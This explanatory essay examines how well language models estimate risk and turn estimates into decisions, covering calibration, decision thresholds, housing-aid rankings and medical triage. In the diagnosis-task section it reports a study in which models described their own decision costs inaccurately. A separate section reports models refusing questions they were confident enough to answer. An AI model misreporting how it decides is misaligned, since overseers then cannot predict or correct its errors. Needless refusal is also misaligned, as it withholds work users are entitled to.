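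When an outcome is rare, even a model that ranks patients well by risk raises many false alarms. *GLoC-EHR* (2026), which predicts death in a set of hospital stays where 3.15% of patients died, therefore also reports the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average share of flagged patients who have the outcome, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to loose. For death within 7 days, BioGPT scored 0.125, or about one in eight.

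### Twelve times too many deaths

Calibration is much worse than ranking when a model has seen no outcomes from the hospital. *MedJev* (2026) tested a language model trained for quick medical decisions. Its average predicted risk of death in hospital was 31.2%, but 2.6% of the patients died.

This error alone gives MedJev a much worse Brier score than predicting the 2.6% base rate for every patient, which would score 0.025. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of the gap between the average prediction and the actual rate, so MedJev's is at least 0.286², or 0.082. The general-purpose model Qwen3.5-9B had an even larger calibration error of 0.426.

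*Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit*, a smaller study, also found overestimates. It had Gemini, Llama, GPT-4 and R1 sort intensive care patients into high, intermediate and low risk. The models put more patients in the high-risk group than the APACHE II score did, and fewer patients in that group died than APACHE II would predict. When the models had discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays, only Gemini identified a low-risk group. The study had only 70 patients from one hospital, too few to rank the models or show that any of them could replace APACHE II.

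The overestimates fit the idea of learned perception, since medical writing dwells on patients who do badly. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) shows how training can have this effect, though its prediction model isn't a language model. That model was trained with equal weight on deaths and survivals and, as expected, overestimated the risk of death. Its raw Brier score on intensive care patients from other hospitals was 0.174, worse than the 0.105 from giving every patient the actual death rate. But *MedJev* doesn't establish the cause of its model's overestimates, which could also come from a tendency toward cautious answers after instruction tuning.

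Whatever the cause, recalibrating predictions against known outcomes can correct much of the error. The usual method, Platt scaling, multiplies the logarithm of each prediction's odds by one number and adds another, with both numbers chosen to fit past cases. This keeps the patients in the same order, so ranking accuracy doesn't change. Recalibration cut MedJev's error for deaths in hospital from 0.286 to 0.007. Its recalibrated errors were also small for 30-day readmission (0.024) and stays of more than seven days (0.027). The intensive care model's error fell from 0.174 to 0.088, below the 0.097 of the standard score, APACHE IVa, although APACHE's figure covers only patients with complete data.

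The correction needs local outcome data, and it may not work for other tasks or patients. In *MedJev*, settings fitted to one task did not consistently improve results on another. The intensive care model's correction was fitted to one hospital's patients, and its predictions for patients from elsewhere were still too extreme. A clinic without its own outcome data would have to use a model's probabilities uncorrected or borrow a correction that may not fit its patients.

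### When the recorded rate answers the wrong question

A calibrated model can still mislead a doctor, because recorded death rates reflect the treatment that patients received. *Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known example from pneumonia data. Patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because doctors treated them more intensively. A model trained on these records would predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, and a hospital that relied on it might send home people who needed intensive treatment.

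Invented numbers show how this happens:

| Pneumonia patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Asthma, ordinary care | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Asthma, all | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |
| No asthma, ordinary care | 10,000 | 1,100 | 11% |

A model that predicts 6.5% for asthma patients is perfectly calibrated on these records. But a doctor deciding whether a patient needs intensive care has to know the risk without it, which is 20%. Scoring the model against more records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because those patients also received intensive care.

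*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether language models notice this when they build a prediction tool. Zhang and Coston gave 11 models a description of a decision, a guide to the data and ten sample records, then asked for code. In the child welfare task, hotline staff decide which reports to investigate, so they need to know the risk to a child if nobody intervenes. The records also include children whose families were investigated and may have received help.

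In the researchers' notation, the records give E[Y | X], the average outcome Y for people with characteristics X. The decision needs E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome the same people would have without the intervention. The simplest solution is to train the tool only on people who didn't receive it. The researchers also accepted two other methods that estimate the same quantity. The shares of answers with suitable code were:

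| Models and instructions | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models tested in August 2026, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Six models tested in August 2026, setting explained | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Five newer models, setting explained | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly always chose a suitable method when the prompt explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and how staff would use the predictions. Without that explanation, they often identified the problem but didn't solve it. In 57% of their child welfare answers, the text mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code ignored this. Most of those answers did warn that the code couldn't estimate what the risk would be without intervention.

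The 2% result in the healthcare task is less alarming than it looks. The outcome was cost instead of death, and only about 0.9% of the patients had received the intervention, so leaving them out would change most predictions very little. In the pneumonia example, nearly all the asthma patients received intensive care, so the same mistake would reverse the conclusion.

Healthcare spending can also be the wrong thing to measure. Zhang and Coston describe a widely used American algorithm that predicted patients' spending as a stand-in for their needs. It appeared well calibrated for spending, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

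A model faces the same difficulty when a doctor asks it directly, "What will happen if we don't treat this patient?", because the question is conditional. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The tournaments score mainly ordinary forecasts, so a high rank in one is weak evidence that a model answers conditional questions well.

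Training on untreated people alone also works only under certain conditions. If doctors gave ordinary care to the 100 asthma patients who looked healthiest, the 20% death rate among them would understate the risk of ordinary care for the rest. If doctors had sent every asthma patient to intensive care, the records would include no untreated asthma patients from whom to estimate that risk. When Zhang and Coston told the newer models to use this method, only 21% of the answers with suitable code named any assumption behind the method.

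## When a model's risk judgement is reliable enough to act on

How accurate a risk estimate has to be depends on the decision someone makes with it and on what a mistake would cost.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, which otherwise happens with probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss (the average over many such cases) is p × L. With it, the cost is always C. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

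p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

The decision threshold is C ÷ L, the cost of the precaution divided by the size of the loss. The precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss, p, is above that threshold. The probability and the cost must cover the same exposure, so the price of a yearly inspection should be paired with the risk per year. If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles. The rule also assumes that only average losses and costs matter. Someone who would be ruined by the loss may sensibly pay more than p × L to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance.

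For example, a factory owner can pay 1,000 for an inspection that would prevent a loss of 1 million. The threshold is 0.1%. The true risk is 0.02%, so the expected loss is only 200, but a model estimates the risk at 1%, which implies an expected loss of 10,000. An owner who trusts the model spends 1,000 to avert an expected loss of 200. Other errors have different consequences:

| True risk | Model's estimate | Owner's decision | Average cost of the error |
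|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1% | Inspect | 800 |
| 0.02% | 0.06% | Don't inspect | 0 |
| 2% | 10% | Inspect | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.05% | Don't inspect | 4,000 |

An error in the risk estimate matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. Missing a necessary inspection can cost far more than making an unnecessary one, which wastes at most its own price. But unnecessary inspections add up. If the owner has 10,000 machines, each with a true risk of 0.02%, inspecting them all costs 10 million and prevents an expected loss of only 2 million.

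An estimate is reliable enough to act on when its likely error couldn't change the decision. Suppose past comparisons show that a model's estimates are wrong by a factor of up to 12 in either direction. An estimate above 1.2% still justifies the inspection, and one below about 0.008% still rules it out. The owner needs a better estimate only if the model's falls between those figures.

### Choosing what to inspect first

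Now suppose the owner has five machines and can afford two inspections. The true risks are 0.005%, 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.2% and 0.5%, and the model multiplies each by 50. The ranking is still correct, which is all the owner needs to choose the two riskiest machines. But deciding which machines need an inspection at all requires calibrated estimates, and the model's estimates put all five above the threshold when only two are.

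A correct risk ranking is enough to set priorities only if a failure would cost the same on every machine. Suppose machine A has a 0.1% risk of losing 1 million and machine B a 0.4% risk of losing 300,000. The expected losses are 1,000 and 1,200, so B should come first. A model that estimates the risks at 1% and 2% ranks the risks correctly, but its estimates imply expected losses of 10,000 and 6,000, which would put A first.

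*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of decision can diverge in cybersecurity ratings. The researchers wrote an imaginary supplier's answers to 18 security questions, on subjects from software records to staff training. Five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and 50 professionals rated the risk of each answer from 0 to 10.

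The models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the professionals' 3.60, but the two sets correlated at 0.81 across the questions. The five answers the professionals rated highest on average were also the models' top five. A company deciding what to ask the supplier about first would get much the same list from either group. But if it followed up on every answer with an average rating of 3 or more, it would follow up on 17 answers using the professionals' ratings and three using the models'.

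Pinto and colleagues' data can't support their conclusion that the models underestimate risk. The supplier is fictional, so there is no record of attacks to check the ratings against, and most of its answers describe good practice. The professionals also disagreed widely, with a typical standard deviation of 2.44 points, and only 21 of the 50 worked in information security. Senior staff and specialists gave higher ratings than the others (3.87 compared with 3.12). ChatGPT's average of 2.92 did not differ significantly from the others' average, although the text of the study reports a significant difference for every model.

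### Ranking households for housing aid

Using a model only to set priorities doesn't make it safe if its ranking is unstable. In St. Louis, housing services use questionnaires to score homeless households so that the most vulnerable can get help first. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of real questionnaires to two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, and had them choose which household should get the more intensive help. The researchers combined these choices into a ranking, and ran the whole procedure twice for single adults, families and young people.

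The two rankings from the same model had rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.48, so a household's place in the queue could depend heavily on which run the staff used. Correlations with the official scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22.

The official scores don't measure true need either, and other researchers have criticised them for bias. For families and young people, the scores were little better than chance at predicting who received intensive help, partly because that depends on what housing is available. To protect applicants' privacy, Pokharel and colleagues used only models they could run on their own computers, so the instability may not extend to larger models.

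They did test eight models, most of them larger, on ten pairs of households from public data. In one version, the models saw only whether each household had a low, medium or high risk of becoming homeless again. Seven of the eight favoured giving long-term housing to the lower-risk household, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the higher-risk one. The official policy puts the most vulnerable first, so most of these models would have reversed its order of priority even with perfect risk estimates.

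### Turning a probability into words

Many people get a risk estimate as a phrase such as "very unlikely". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models could choose suitable phrases when given the numbers. Each model received 100 simulated predictions of an event's probability. It chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the prediction was.

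The main score, from 0 to 1, measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher numbers, with a penalty for leaving some phrases unused. It is closer to ranking accuracy than to calibration, which is what Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call it. GPT-5.4 scored highest for likelihood at 0.96, followed by Qwen3 32B at 0.78. GPT-5.4's phrases also came close to the probabilities that experts attach to them, with an average error of 8 percentage points.

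No model scored above 0.40 for certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Most models chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" whether the simulated predictions were tightly grouped or spread out. GPT-5.4's low score is partly due to how the researchers defined certainty, and it rose to 0.57 when they used the variance of the predictions instead. Giving the models summary figures instead of 100 raw numbers did not improve the scores.

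The lowest typical probability in the test was 5%, so the results don't cover rare harms. Seven phrases would also be too few to tell small probabilities apart. The factory owner would probably get the same phrase for 0.02% and 0.5%, although the threshold lies between them.

### Answering, deferring and the cost of mistakes

An AI system may also have to decide whether to act on its own judgement or leave the matter to a person. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 conference, tested this with multiple-choice questions. In one version, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8, and a refusal scored 0. If q is the probability of being right, answering is worthwhile when

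q × 1 − (1 − q) × 8 > 0, or q > 8/9, about 89%

The models answered far too often when wrong answers were heavily penalised. In the most extreme version, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o refused 7% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%. Under the same scoring, they refused 93% to 99% of the time when the task was to gamble on which of four boxes held a prize.

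The models' written reasoning suggests why. The researchers read 100 answers to the science questions and found an expected-value calculation in only four, compared with 95 of 100 in the gamble. In one science answer without this calculation, a model that was 95% confident refused to answer because the penalty was so large. It should have answered, because the expected score from answering was 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

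Scores improved when the model answered the question, stated its confidence, and decided whether to submit the answer in three separate requests. With the 8-point penalty, the average score of six models rose from −0.57 to −0.16 on medical exam questions and from −3.47 to −1.31 on the science questions. Both averages were still below the 0 that a model would have scored by refusing every question. An overconfident model can answer too often even if it does the calculation correctly. Most of these models date from 2024, but separate requests also helped two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, in a small test.

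Outside such tests, the model usually isn't given a list of penalties, and its decisions imply a threshold that the user can't see. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated these thresholds in four simplified diagnosis tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. A model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer.

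Choosing among these options requires two thresholds. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness 9 and deferring 0.3, and let p be the probability of illness. Diagnosing the illness has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 1, which is below 0.3 when p is above 70%. Ruling it out has an expected loss of p × 9, which is below 0.3 when p is under about 3.3%. Between these thresholds, deferring has the lowest expected loss.

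The researchers asked each model for the probability of illness and, separately, for a decision. They then calculated which costs would best explain its decisions. They also asked the model what costs it would use. The table shows how many decisions each set of costs could explain:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs fitted to its decisions when given the true probability |
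|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities were a poor guide to their decisions. These descriptions usually overstated how much more weight the models gave to avoiding a missed illness than to avoiding a false alarm. A hospital that relied on a model's description could be badly wrong about how many cases the model would miss.

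Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of the settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care, and people at home now ask chatbots to do it. Under-triage sends someone to care that is less urgent than they need, and over-triage sends them to care that is more urgent than necessary.

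The most worrying result is that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, rated 52% of the emergencies in one test as less urgent than they were. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, for 960 answers. The system recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told patients with impending respiratory failure or diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to be examined within 24 to 48 hours.

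The study also gives figures of 48% for emergencies and 35% for non-urgent cases. The 48% matches the share of emergencies that the system triaged correctly, so the 35% is probably the same measure for non-urgent cases. If so, the system got about two-thirds of non-urgent cases wrong, presumably mostly through false alarms.

Tests of general chatbots found lower error rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions from patients about breathing problems, and *Large language models for late-life depression* used cases of depression in older people:

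| Subject and chatbot | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing, ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Breathing, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Breathing, Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Depression, ChatGPT | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| Depression, Gemini | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Depression, Doubao | 22.2% | 11.1% |

These percentages cover all the answers, including those to patients who were not seriously ill. For the high-risk breathing cases alone, under-triage rose to 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini and 22% for Grok. ChatGPT Health's rate was 52%, but the gap could come from differences in the cases, the products or the definitions of an emergency, so it doesn't show that the health product is worse.

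The mix of cases also affects what an accuracy score means. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89% of the time, but half the cases needed immediate emergency care. Suppose a chatbot misses 10% of emergencies and sends 8% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. In a test with 50 emergencies and 50 other cases, it sends 45 people to hospital correctly and four unnecessarily. If 1,000 people use it at home and ten have an emergency, it sends nine correctly and about 79 unnecessarily. Its accuracy is about the same in both settings, but the share of its referrals that are real emergencies falls from 92% to 10%.

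Human triage is also imperfect. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared triage decisions for about 1,500 children. ChatGPT 4o agreed with the doctors in 76.1% of cases, nurses in 53.1% and Grok 3 in 47.0%. The study used the doctors' decisions as the standard, so it can't show how often the doctors were wrong.

Patients also don't always follow the advice, so records of harm depend on more than its quality. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review of AI triage tools in general, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. None of the studies it reviewed attributed a serious adverse event to the tools. In one of them, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies had not visited an emergency department within 48 hours.

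A triage recommendation depends on a risk estimate and a threshold for acting on it. When ChatGPT Health told a patient with ketoacidosis to wait a day, it may have underestimated the danger, or it may have estimated the danger correctly but set the threshold for recommending a hospital too high. More medical statistics might correct the estimate but not the threshold. Researchers would have to ask for the probability and the recommendation separately, as Yamin and colleagues did, to find out which was wrong.

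### Supplying a recorded figure

If a model's base rate is wrong, a user can look up the right one and put it in the question. The question also needs to specify the harm, exposure and reference class the figure covers, or the model may apply it to the wrong case.

DangerMaps, an experimental travel app (Oppenlaender, 2025), shows how difficult this can be. It colours 75-metre-wide squares on a city map by how safe they are for a traveller of a given age and sex. For each square, the app gives GPT-3.5 German government travel advice, Wikipedia pages on crime, crime ratings by users of the website Numbeo, and a list of nearby features such as street lights and shops. The model rates the square from 0 to 100.

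Only some of this material records harm. The travel advice is a policy label, and the Numbeo ratings are largely perceptions. The crime information mostly describes whole countries or cities, so it can't show which of two streets is safer, and none of it gives the risk per walk. Retrieval can therefore bring in the same perceptions and labels it was meant to replace.

The app's ratings at first used only part of the scale. Oppenlaender changed the instructions until the ratings spread from 0 to 100, and calls this calibration, but it didn't involve comparing the ratings with recorded harm. The study shows that such an app can work technically and leaves the accuracy of its ratings to later research.

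Giving a model a relevant figure doesn't always correct its answer. GPT-4o mini's neighbourhood ratings, for example, were still wrong when the question stated the crime percentile. In the diagnosis tasks, giving models the true probability of illness made their decisions more consistent, but it also made the models less willing to defer, which changed the trade-offs their decisions implied. The size of the error in a model's own probability did not predict the benefit.

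Naming the reference class has even less direct support. In the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, telling models to consider several reference classes barely changed their forecasts. Naming the class may still help readers notice when a figure doesn't cover their case, even if the model's answer doesn't account for the mismatch.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

Once someone has a probability, a cost and a loss, an ordinary program can apply the threshold exactly. This would avoid the failure in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, where models that could calculate an expected value usually didn't. The paper suggests giving the model a calculator for the last step, but its main experiments only split the task into separate requests, so they support separating the steps more than using code.

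Code also lets a reader check the assumptions, such as whether the program divides deaths by patients or by operations. Those assumptions can still be wrong, and in Zhang and Coston's study, models often wrote working code that estimated the wrong risk.

### Changing the name or the label

A user can test an answer by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and asking again. This takes little effort and can reveal faults that don't show up in an accuracy score. In the ChatGPT Health study, some versions of the cases included relatives or friends who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, including them multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. Changing the patient's race or sex had no significant effect, but the study was too imprecise to rule out an effect large enough to matter.

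The unchanged question should first be run several times, because models as unstable as those that ranked the homeless households could give different answers by chance alone. A change in the answer may also be justified, because a neighbourhood's name or a drug's legal status can carry real information. An answer that stays the same may still be wrong. For example, a model that put every risk at 1% would always pass the test. The test can therefore identify some unreliable answers, but it can't establish that an answer is reliable.

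### Recalibrating on local outcomes

Of these remedies, recalibration has the strongest evidence, because researchers have tested it against real outcomes, such as the hospital deaths in *MedJev*. But the number of recorded cases it needs rises quickly as the harm gets rarer.

The factory owner might want to check whether machines that the model puts at 1% have a risk above the 0.1% threshold. If the risk were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no losses in n machine-years would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. So the owner would need about 3,000 machine-years without a loss to be reasonably sure that the risk is below the threshold. A large insurer may have such records, but one factory probably won't.

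There is no outcome data for a harm that has never happened. Adjusting a model to fit simulated expert panels instead would only match it to another set of opinions.

### Who sets the threshold

Even a perfectly calibrated probability isn't enough to decide what to do. Two hospitals with the same 5% risk estimate can reasonably make different decisions if one has a free bed and the other would have to turn someone away. The level of risk that justifies acting depends on the harms of each choice, and the people who would bear those harms may disagree about how serious they are.

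Yamin and colleagues' evidence is a strong reason not to leave this choice to the model. The models misreported the costs behind their decisions and only partly followed other people's costs. According to the housing study, models may also use a risk estimate for the opposite of the policy's purpose. Safety judges also mix risk and policy, since their verdicts change with the strictness of the rules they apply.

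People can set the threshold while a model estimates the risk. The professionals who rated the imaginary supplier disagreed too much for us to assume that human estimates are always better. A hospital could have a model estimate the probability of an emergency, recalibrate the estimates on its own patients, and have a program compare them with a threshold that the staff have written down. If the staff later found they were missing too many emergencies, they could lower the threshold without changing the model.
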